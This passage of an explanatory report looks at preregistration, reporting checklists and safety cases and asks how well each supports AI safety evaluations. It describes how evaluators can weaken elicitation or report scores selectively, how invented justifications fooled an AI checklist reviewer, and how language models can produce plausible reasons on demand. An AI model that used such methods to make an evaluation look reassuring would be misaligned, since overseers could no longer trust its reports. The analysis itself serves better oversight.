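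Developers could partly solve this by asking evaluators to make forecasts that can be checked. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and the threshold is 45%. The evaluator writes that there is a 10% chance that an outside team will get the model above 45% within three months. If no team does, her Brier score is 0.02, on a scale where 0 is best and 2 is worst. If one does, it is 1.62. If she had admitted that her harness was weak and put the chance at 40%, she would have scored 0.32 or 0.72. Over many forecasts, she would do best by being honest about how good her elicitation was. This would only work if the developer let outside teams try and some of them tried hard.

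## What did preregistration and reporting checklists change in science?

Scientists have spent more than a decade trying to stop researchers from fitting their reasons to their results. They mostly use plans registered before researchers see their data and checklists completed when writing up a study. Both have made studies easier to check. The evidence that they have made the studies themselves better is weaker, and much of it compares researchers who chose to use a plan or checklist with researchers who didn't.

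### Many routes to a positive result

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show that people can sense the future. *Study preregistration* recounts that his methods resembled those of many mainstream psychology studies, which suggested that their findings could be just as spurious.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, published the same year, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn explained how this could happen. They simulated studies of effects that didn't exist. A researcher who runs one fixed analysis gets a false positive 5% of the time. Their simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. At least one of the possible analyses gave a significant result 61% of the time. An evaluator who runs five variants of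 a safety test and reports the lowest score benefits from luck in the same way.

Reformers have tried three remedies. In a basic preregistration, researchers put a dated description of the study in a public registry. The description may include little more than the topic and the main outcome. In a detailed analysis plan, researchers also commit to which data they will exclude, which statistical model they will use and which results they will report. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results.

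### How often researchers kept to their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge. The articles relied on 38 plans, which the journal had not reviewed. The researchers had to set aside 11 of the plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final version and seven because basic details were missing, such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

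Of the 27 studies that could be checked, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. Each of the other 24 made at least one change that its article didn't fully disclose. The table shows where the changes were most common.

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all changes | Studies with undisclosed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 5 | 12 |
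| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

These counts are probably cautious, because Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, and asked them to comment on the findings. But many of the changes were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake and said so. Another team excluded four people who clearly hadn't followed the instructions, although its plan had no rule for this. It disclosed this and reported that including them changed none of the results. An AI evaluator who discards runs in which the network crashed could do the same by publishing the score with and without those runs.

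Later checks found similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological details and that undisclosed changes were frequent. Plans written on more comprehensive templates were usually more complete, but plans showed no sign of improving over time. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of a small sample, kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

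Some registrations omit the hypothesis they are supposed to record. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, looked at 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis. In 80, the registration contained no hypothesis, and in 13 it contained a different one. A reader who saw only the word "preregistered" would think that the predictions in all 134 were made in advance.

Researchers could count these discrepancies only because the plans existed. But filing a plan isn't enough to enforce it. Someone has to compare it with the finished report, and for these psychology articles, nobody did so until outside researchers decided to study them. A regulator that required AI developers to register their tests would need staff to make this comparison.

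### A registration with and without a plan

Economists usually register randomised trials with the American Economic Association, whose registry requires only a few details and makes an analysis plan optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore separate the effect of registering a trial from the effect of planning its analysis. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles in 15 leading journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

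Their method relies on the z-statistic, the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect conventionally counts as significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic exceeds 1.96. Because this threshold is only a convention, results should be about as common just below it as just above it. But if researchers keep adjusting their analyses until they cross the threshold, or if journals reject papers that fall short, results will pile up just above it.

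The researchers found no evidence that preregistration alone was associated with a smaller cluster of results near the 5% significance threshold. The cluster was smaller when preregistered trials also had an analysis plan. Trials that explicitly discussed their sample size or their chance of detecting an effect also showed fewer signs of selection.

Economists who write a plan may be more careful anyway, which could explain part of the difference. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that elite or experienced economists preregistered more often, but they couldn't measure carefulness. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. Economists who write a plan voluntarily presumably want to be bound by it, and others could meet a requirement with a vague one.

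Since 2018 the association's own journals have required researchers to register field experiments, but not to do so in advance. Only 35% of the test results from randomised trials in these journals came from articles registered before the trial ended. If a rule required AI evaluators to record their reasons but set no deadline, they could likewise comply without gaining the rule's benefit.

### More reasons for the sample size

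*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics from the same years. If preregistration stops researchers from hunting for positive results, the preregistered studies should report fewer of them. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

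The comparison could have missed a real difference. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. For the others, they had to count nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones that the authors may have had no reason to exaggerate.

The preregistered studies did differ in design. More of them based their sample size on a power analysis (55%, compared with 23% of the others), which calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Their median sample was also larger, at 216 people compared with 116. Better writing alone could not have produced this improvement in the research itself.

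But people who preregister may be more conscientious, and may have recruited more participants anyway. Van den Akker and colleagues discuss other studies that cast doubt on whether asking researchers to justify their sample size made the samples larger. Toth and colleagues found that 72% of preregistered studies gave a reason for their sample size, compared with 29% of others, but studies that gave a reason didn't have larger samples. Bakker and colleagues found that studies using preregistration templates that recommended a power analysis had no larger samples than studies using templates that didn't.

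This is close to a direct test of written justification. When researchers were asked to explain a choice, they explained it more often but chose much as before. One older finding suggests otherwise. Studies under an American funding scheme that required a power analysis were better able to detect small and medium effects. But the people who read the power analysis could refuse to fund the study, and if they approved it, they also paid for participants.

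### Review before the results exist

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested a hypothesis. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists probably don't guess right 96% of the time, so some of this gap must come from selection in the ordinary literature. Some could also come from who uses registered reports and for what. A researcher who doubts a famous finding has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication even if the finding fails to replicate, while a researcher with a safe hypothesis gains less from the guarantee. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers count. The 96% includes hypotheses that were only partly supported, and van den Akker and colleagues got 68% for ordinary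 studies by counting more of the results in each.

The evidence on effect sizes favours registered reports less clearly. Schäfer and Schwarz, in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in studies without preregistration. Within the preregistered group, the average was 0.18 for registered reports and 0.22 for the rest. That difference wasn't significant, but with only 16 registered reports, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

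In a registered report, researchers commit to a plan early, experts can improve the design while there is still time, and publication no longer depends on the outcome. The comparison by Scheel and colleagues can't show which of these matters most. If the benefit comes from expert review, AI developers could get it by showing their plans to an outside institute before the first run. They would have to concede much more if it comes from guaranteed publication, because they would have to commit to publishing the score and acting on it.

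In AI safety, the temptation is also to favor negative results, because a developer usually hopes to find that its model can't do something dangerous, whereas a psychologist usually hopes to find an effect. The counterpart of a literature with 96% positive results would be a long series of model reports that all rule out danger.

### Checklists and the work behind them

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. Its items include how the researchers generated the random sequence that assigned people to groups, and how they kept staff from predicting the next assignment. Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on CONSORT for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete on 25 items than reports in other journals, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. A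 journal can endorse the checklist without sending back incomplete papers.

Dechartres and colleagues (2017) looked at both the reporting and the conduct of about 20,000 trials. Between the late 1980s and 2011–14, the share of reports that didn't make clear how the random sequence was generated fell from 69% to 31%. Better reporting doesn't necessarily mean better trials, but among the trials with clear reports, the share that had used an inadequate method also fell, so conduct improved too. The CONSORT checklist may have contributed, since researchers who know they will have to describe their method have a reason to use a good one. But trial registries, better training and stricter funders arrived in the same period, and nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the checklist.

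In the year that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist, the share of its accepted papers with public code rose from under half to about three-quarters (Pineau et al., 2021). NeurIPS also began encouraging authors to submit code that year, which probably raised the share more than the checklist did.

The current NeurIPS checklist asks authors to justify each answer in a sentence or two. Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant that read authors' papers and commented on their checklist answers. Most authors who responded to a survey found it useful and planned to revise their paper or their answers. But the researchers showed that authors could also get better ratings from the assistant by making up justifications without changing the research. Evaluators could do the same if a developer used AI to check their forms.

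Cochrane's reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias under several headings and have to explain each rating in writing. Hartling and colleagues (2009) had pairs of reviewers rate the same trials and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.74 on how trials generated their random sequence, which is fairly easy to look up, but 0.13 on selective reporting, which requires guessing what the researchers left out. Cochrane later revised the rating tool, and Minozzi and colleagues (2020) had four experienced raters try the new version. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.16.

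Experts can still disagree when they have to give written reasons for their judgments. These studies had no comparison group that rated trials without giving reasons, so agreement might be even lower without that requirement. Written support helps two reviewers who disagree see whether they read different passages or read the same passage differently. Deciding whether a model's score rules out a danger is more like judging selective reporting than judging a trial's random sequence, so a regulator should expect evaluators to reach different conclusions even when they argue them well.

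### Novices in a virology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used nearly all of these tools in an AI safety study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They registered the trial before participants began, had an independent statistician assign people to groups at random, and followed the 2025 version of CONSORT. They registered a statistical analysis plan after the trial had started, but before anyone who analysed the data knew which participants had used AI.

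The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. Staff taught them safety but no biology, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. All the materials, including the virus, were harmless.

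The primary endpoint, the main test the researchers had named in advance, was completing the three core tasks out of five: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The researchers reported many other analyses, and a reader could build quite different headlines from them:

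| Analysis | Fixed before unblinding? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Yes, as the primary endpoint | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Growing cells, all participants | Yes, as a secondary outcome | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Yes, as a supporting analysis | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | No | 1.42 times as likely to succeed with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

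Without a registered endpoint, a team that wanted to show danger could have led with the statistically significant cell results for regular attenders, and one that wanted to reassure people could have reported only the core tasks. Hong and colleagues named the primary endpoint in advance, so readers know that nobody picked it for its result, and they can give the other analyses less weight without ignoring them.

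The researchers chose the model behind the 1.42 estimate after they saw how few people had finished. It combines all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. This is a sensible response to sparse data, and three alternative models gave broadly similar overall estimates. The 1.42 figure is for a single typical task. For completing all three core tasks, the same model estimated 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people completed 21 of these with AI than without it. These results suggest that AI helped a little. But the researchers could have pooled the data in other ways, and the registration does not rule out that they happened to pick a method that made AI look more helpful. They acknowledge this by labelling the analysis post hoc.

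### What the registered endpoint left open

The trial was too small given how few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group, assuming from pilot simulations that 18.8% would complete the tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the AI group would have finished, but only five and four did. Outside experts and forecasters had also overestimated completion, predicting 12% and 27%.

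The researchers wrote down in advance why they chose their sample size, with explicit numbers, and their reasoning was wrong. It was still useful because readers can see exactly which assumption failed. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, detecting a doubling with the 90% power the researchers had aimed for would take about 350 people in each group by the usual formula, and the next team can plan for that. That team could not have learned anything from a vague reason such as "comparable to earlier studies".

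The registration also didn't settle what the result means for safety. The planned test was designed to detect whether AI improved success at all, and failing to find an improvement doesn't show that any improvement is too small to worry about. To show that, someone has to decide how much help would be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this. The interval for the primary endpoint runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times, so if officials would worry about AI doubling a novice's chance of success, that remains possible. If they would worry only about a tripling, the same data are evidence against it. A developer could therefore present the trial as reassuring or inconclusive by choosing the threshold afterwards.

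The researchers could have closed this gap with a registered plan, for example to claim a rule-out only if the upper end of the interval fell below 2. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, an evaluator likewise commits in advance to a 60% threshold.

Registration doesn't make a test more realistic either. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and treated the tasks as separate exercises instead of one continuous project, which would make the work easier than an attacker would find it. Other features could make the trial understate the danger. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The researchers advise against treating the results as a worst case.

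### Changing the plan in the open

The trial also shows how to depart from a plan. On the second day, the researchers introduced an easier standard for the pipetting exercise because so few participants were passing that hardly anyone could have moved on. Before analysing the results, they replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original. They explained that participants had received too little of one ingredient to produce the original amount, and they based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve.

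That last change affects the primary endpoint and would look suspicious in an ordinary study, but the people who made it didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the figure that favoured one group. They also published the old and new figures, their reason, and when they made the change. This is most of what a decision record should contain, and it makes the change much easier to trust than the undisclosed changes in the psychology articles.

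AI evaluators can rarely blind themselves this way. A team that tests a new model knows which model it is testing and usually which result its employer would like. But people without that knowledge could make some of the choices. A developer could mix unlabeled transcripts from the new model and an older one before its graders score them. The person who decides whether to discard crashed runs could see the crash logs but not the scores.

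### Registering a test that takes minutes

Few AI safety evaluations are preregistered, though *Safety Under Scaffolding* was. The "internal pre-registered thresholds" that OpenAI mentioned to METR wouldn't count as a preregistration by the standard of Claesen and colleagues, who accepted a plan only if it was public, time-stamped, unalterable and held by a third party.

Preregistration is less reliable when a test is quick to run. Nobody could have secretly run the laboratory trial, which put 153 people through eight weeks of virology, and then registered the plan that gave the best result. But an evaluator with access to a model can run a benchmark, look at the score and register a plan all in one day. The date on the registration would be genuine, but it wouldn't prove that the plan came before the result.

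A registration date helps only if the evaluator couldn't have seen the results before it. This is easy to arrange for outside evaluators. If a developer gives an institute access to a new model on 1 September, that model's scores can't have influenced a plan the institute registered on 25 August. A developer's own team has access from the start, so it would have to fix its plan before training finishes, or have someone else hold back part of the test questions until the plan is on file. Even then, the team would know how earlier versions of the model had done, and could choose tests on which those versions did badly.

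## When do safety arguments written for approval become a formality?

A written safety argument becomes a formality when everyone involved expects it to end in approval. Engineers have seen this happen in dangerous industries, where regulators have required such arguments, called safety cases, for decades. AI researchers and developers are now borrowing the format.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers break the main claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. In the infrastructure example, the main claim might be that an insider with the model's help still couldn't damage the plant. Three narrower claims could support it: the model can't move between machines on a simulated network, the real network is at least as hard to attack, and no insider could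 build a much better harness. Test scores are evidence only for the first. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, which here would show no evidence under the other two claims until somebody finds some.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need one before they can be approved. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for cars, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

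Safety arguments appeal to regulators because a rulebook covers only the hazards its writers thought of. The company building a new kind of system usually knows it better than the regulator does, so the regulator makes the company find the hazards and explain how it controls them. This reasoning suits AI, where there are few standard tests to require. The weakness of this approach is that the company writing the argument also wants the approval.

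### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod when the accident happened. It was completed in March 2005 after nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

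The ministry had paid the aircraft's manufacturer to write the case. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a summary of Haddon-Cave's review, the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among these, so a careful reader could have seen that nobody had dealt with it. But the ministry's project team didn't properly read or check the work.

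In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the ministry signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had not helped to write the case, and very few of them knew it existed. Those who did work on it mostly assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

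Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants made them long to justify their invoices, gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and tended to give customers the answer they wanted. Auditors then checked the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground.

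Inquiries like these follow disasters, so they show how safety cases fail but not how often. If an engineer prevents a crash by noticing a hot pipe while writing a safety case, nobody holds an inquiry. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the military write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the equipment.

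For AI, this suggests that the evaluators who ran the tests should write the argument. But a developer's own staff may want the release as much as the manufacturer wanted a satisfied customer. They are better informed than outside writers but no more impartial, so someone outside the company still has to check the argument.

### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents her main objection, confirmation bias, alongside Haddon-Cave's. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She has also suggested that regulators who read these arguments adopt the same mindset instead of challenging them.

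Ladkin (2014) asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, why, if this bias is such a big problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft for the American regulator don't show it too. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, pointed out that some companies submit the same argument for the same equipment under both systems, and said they had seen no systematic bias in how assessors treated it.

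Civil aviation has this problem too. In January 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s failed, and one caught fire. The American accident investigators found that Boeing's authorised representatives and the regulator's engineers had repeatedly reviewed the battery assessment without noticing that it didn't justify critical assumptions. This suggests that Leveson is right about the bias, but that it may affect anyone who has to demonstrate safety to get approval, not only people who write safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

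### Recording the objections

If engineers can't avoid the bias, they can try to counteract it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually come in only occasionally and late. Its method requires the people writing a safety case to search for objections throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific reason for doubting the argument a defeater. For the claim that a model can't move between machines, a defeater might be that the simulated network crashes in long sessions. The people writing the safety case can also write a countercase, a complete argument that the system is not safe.

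The method also asks how well each piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure, due to the statistician I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

strength = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose a model without the ability fails the network test 95% of the time. If the harness is poor, a model with the ability might fail 80% of the time, so the ratio of the two failure rates is only 1.19. An evaluator who started out 50% sure that the model lacked the ability should be 54% sure after seeing it fail. With a good harness, a capable model might fail only 20% of the time. The ratio would then be 4.75, and the evaluator should become 83% sure. A report would describe both results as "the model failed".

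According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), when nobody can answer an objection, the people responsible have to accept it as a remaining doubt. In the infrastructure example, someone would have to sign the decision to go ahead without a network test.

A team can still fill the record with weak objections that it knows how to answer. A related method expresses confidence as the number of defeaters (objections to the argument) resolved out of the number found. If a team has found ten and resolved eight, it writes 8|10. It could then add ten trivial objections, answer them all and write 18|20. Many readers would take this as a rise in confidence from 80% to 90%, although the same two doubts remain, and one of them could be the missing network test.

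### Evidence for either approach

Neither ordinary safety cases nor the version with recorded objections has good experimental support. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the method's value poor. The main review they cite relies on literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They consider reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. A proper comparison would require a company to run an expensive safety process twice on the same system, which managers are unlikely to approve.

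Methods for calculating confidence in an argument have the same problem. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, their proponents usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or historical study. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about AI and cyberattacks because it is among the most developed methods. It also notes that in a study of 19 practitioners, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

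The closest experiments, on judges and auditors, give mixed evidence. Writing reasons for both outcomes seemed to help the judges, which supports recording objections. But a safety case splits a claim into parts, as the auditors' component memo did, so a team could collect reassuring evidence for each part and overlook the one serious objection.

### Tests that can't bring bad news

Rae and Alexander (*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, 2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without telling them much about real problems. They found examples in the records of four disasters and near-disasters.

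In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well had sealed it. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that fluid was leaking in. It did rise, but the crew decided that the surrounding pipe must be squeezing the drill pipe, and measured the pressure in a smaller pipe instead. The pressure there stayed low, so they judged that the well had passed, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

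The maker of the Boeing 787's battery drove a nail through one cell in a single documented test and concluded that a short circuit would not spread. The company that designed the power unit used this conclusion, Boeing used that company's analysis, and the regulator reviewed Boeing's. The final assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two incidents happened within the first 52,000 hours, a rate nearly 400,000 times higher. AI developers who justify each model by comparing it with the last one could pass on an early mistake in the same way.

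If AI evaluations had this problem, teams would rerun or repair tests after alarming scores but not after reassuring ones. Managers would demand proof that a model was dangerous but accept weak evidence that it was safe, as NASA's managers did before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Release schedules would leave no time to act on a bad result. Rae and Alexander think this lack of time matters because people who can't fix a problem put their effort into supporting what they already believe.

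Rae and Alexander suggest counting how often safety work leads to a significant change in a design or operation. An AI developer could count how often its evaluations delayed a release, strengthened a safeguard or led to another test. If none of 40 evaluations did, the tests might be missing problems, or the models might really have been safe. Planting faults to see whether the tests find them would help to show which. Rae and Alexander chose their cases because accidents had followed, so they can't say how common the problem is in ordinary work, though they suspect that the conditions for it are widespread.

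### Paperwork that accumulates

Safety clutter is work done in the name of safety that doesn't make anything safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) examines it in construction through three expert focus groups and visits to 11 building sites. The paper distinguishes activities that never had much value from useful ones that became clutter because of how people carried them out. For example, a good checklist becomes clutter if workers can't get at it or have to fill it in three times.

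Raheemy and colleagues build on earlier research by Rae and others, which identified three sources of clutter: duplicating safety work, applying rules where they don't belong, and specifying simple tasks in too much detail. Clutter grows because organisations find it easier to add a task than to remove one, since an accident or a new rule gives them a reason to add a form and few events give them a reason to abolish one.

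In AI evaluation, clutter would include rewriting the same account of elicitation for a European regulator, a Californian regulator and a model report. It would also include requiring the same biology form for a small translation model as for the developer's most capable model, and adding fields to that form after every incident without ever removing any. A developer could check for clutter by asking which fields anyone had used to make a decision in the past year.

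Clutter clearly takes time, but Raheemy and colleagues accept that researchers still need more evidence that it causes serious injuries. Cutting it carelessly could also do harm, since a field that nobody used last year may later reveal a problem.

### Audits and symbols

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual. Auditors often can't inspect what people care about, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then reshapes its work to leave the records that auditors want. The audit gives people some reassurance, though the auditors may have learned little about the work.

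An AI auditor would be doing this if it confirmed that a developer had an elicitation procedure, that the forms were complete and that a manager had signed each one, but never ran the model or read a transcript. It would report many missing signatures and few wrong scores. These checks have some use, because a company with no procedure probably does elicit badly. But the auditor would approve the decision to drop the network task as long as somebody had signed for it.

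The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related problem in American employment law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The law banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, some of which changed little. Judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define compliance.

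In AI, too, regulators or courts might treat a published framework, a safety committee or an outside evaluator as evidence that a model was safe, whatever the evaluator had found. The European Code is exposed to this risk because it measures elicitation against the state of the art, which developers do much to set. If they all used weak harnesses and explained them in similar language, a regulator might come to regard weak harnesses as normal. A regulator with its own testers would be harder to mislead.

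### What silence meant in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a documentation rule can also produce hardly any documents. Employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023.

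The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

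The study found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but it couldn't show that they broke the law. An employer might have used no such software, or used some but decided that its recruiters' judgment mattered more. It might also have ignored the law, or posted the audit where the investigators couldn't find it. The share of covered employers with a known audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 whose audits were found.

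Employers also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, and outsiders had no reason to challenge an employer that published nothing.

The city could have made employers' silence easier to interpret by requiring them to explain why they weren't covered. An inspector could check a claim such as "Our recruiters see the score but give more weight to the interview" against the records. AI model reports need similar explanations for missing tests. If a report doesn't mention a test of movement between machines, the team may have judged it unnecessary, tried it and dropped it, or never thought of it. An entry such as "not tested, because the simulated network crashed" would at least show which. Evaluators can't write entries for tests they never thought of, so a regulator would need to supply its own list of tests.

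### Time taken from testing

Employees can spend so much time writing elaborate safety arguments that they do little to make the system safe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture" and gives the Nimrod aircraft as an example. AI evaluators are especially vulnerable to this because they may have only days for the whole evaluation.

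Suppose five evaluators have ten business days, or 400 working hours between them, and make 60 discretionary choices. If they write a full record of every choice, at an hour and a half each, they will spend 90 hours on records, nearly a quarter of their time. If they write full records only for the six choices most likely to change the conclusion and spend five minutes recording each of the others, they will need 13.5 hours, or about 3%.

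The shorter version requires evaluators to judge early which choices matter, and they could get this wrong. The crashing network, for example, could easily pass for a minor technical fault. A reviewer could reduce this risk by picking a few of the five-minute entries and asking for the full reasons. Some of the writing also saves time later, since the next team won't have to rediscover why the network task was unreliable.

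### Reasons at almost no cost

A detailed, specific reason used to be some evidence of effort because it took time to write. Language models can now produce one in seconds. An evaluator can ask a model to justify using a small budget and get three fluent paragraphs about realistic attackers, then get just as much text arguing the opposite. Unless the evaluator's prompt includes the actual reason for choosing the small budget, the model can only supply one that sounds plausible.

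Something similar has happened to job applications on a website for freelancers, which Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied in *Making Talk Cheap*. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job, but afterwards they were not. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Regulators have more ways to question a developer than employers have to question a freelancer, but careful evaluators could still lose the advantage that a well-argued report used to give them.

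Making safety arguments easier to write also shifts work to the reader. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants gave safety cases a "thud factor", but the ministry in effect paid for each page. A developer with a language model can produce 2,000 pages for almost nothing, and a regulator who spends three minutes on each will need 100 hours. If the regulator uses another model to read them, it may be that no person considers the reasons, and invented reasons may succeed, as they did with the NeurIPS checklist assistant.

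A team could also ask a language model to write a countercase before the first run, which might well include the objection that crashes could bias the score. This would be useful if the evaluators then investigated the objections. If they had the model answer them as well, the record would show many objections as resolved, but the evaluation would stay the same.

Reviewers therefore need to rely less on how polished a justification is and more on evidence that is still hard to fake. They can ask the engineer who dropped the network task how often the network crashed, when in the session it crashed, and what the team tried first. Someone who made the decision should be able to answer without preparation. Reviewers can also check the stated reason against the run logs, or rerun the part of the test it concerns.

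These problems bear on OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 to require safety cases for frontier training. The clear advantage of asking for the argument before training is that the developer can still change its plans. But the model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier or smaller models and from forecasts, and fluent argument can take the place of missing evidence. The developer may also have already committed billions of dollars to the hardware. If a regulator receives the safety case a week before the run starts, the regulator will be under heavy pressure to approve it, much like the officials at the PowerPoint session.
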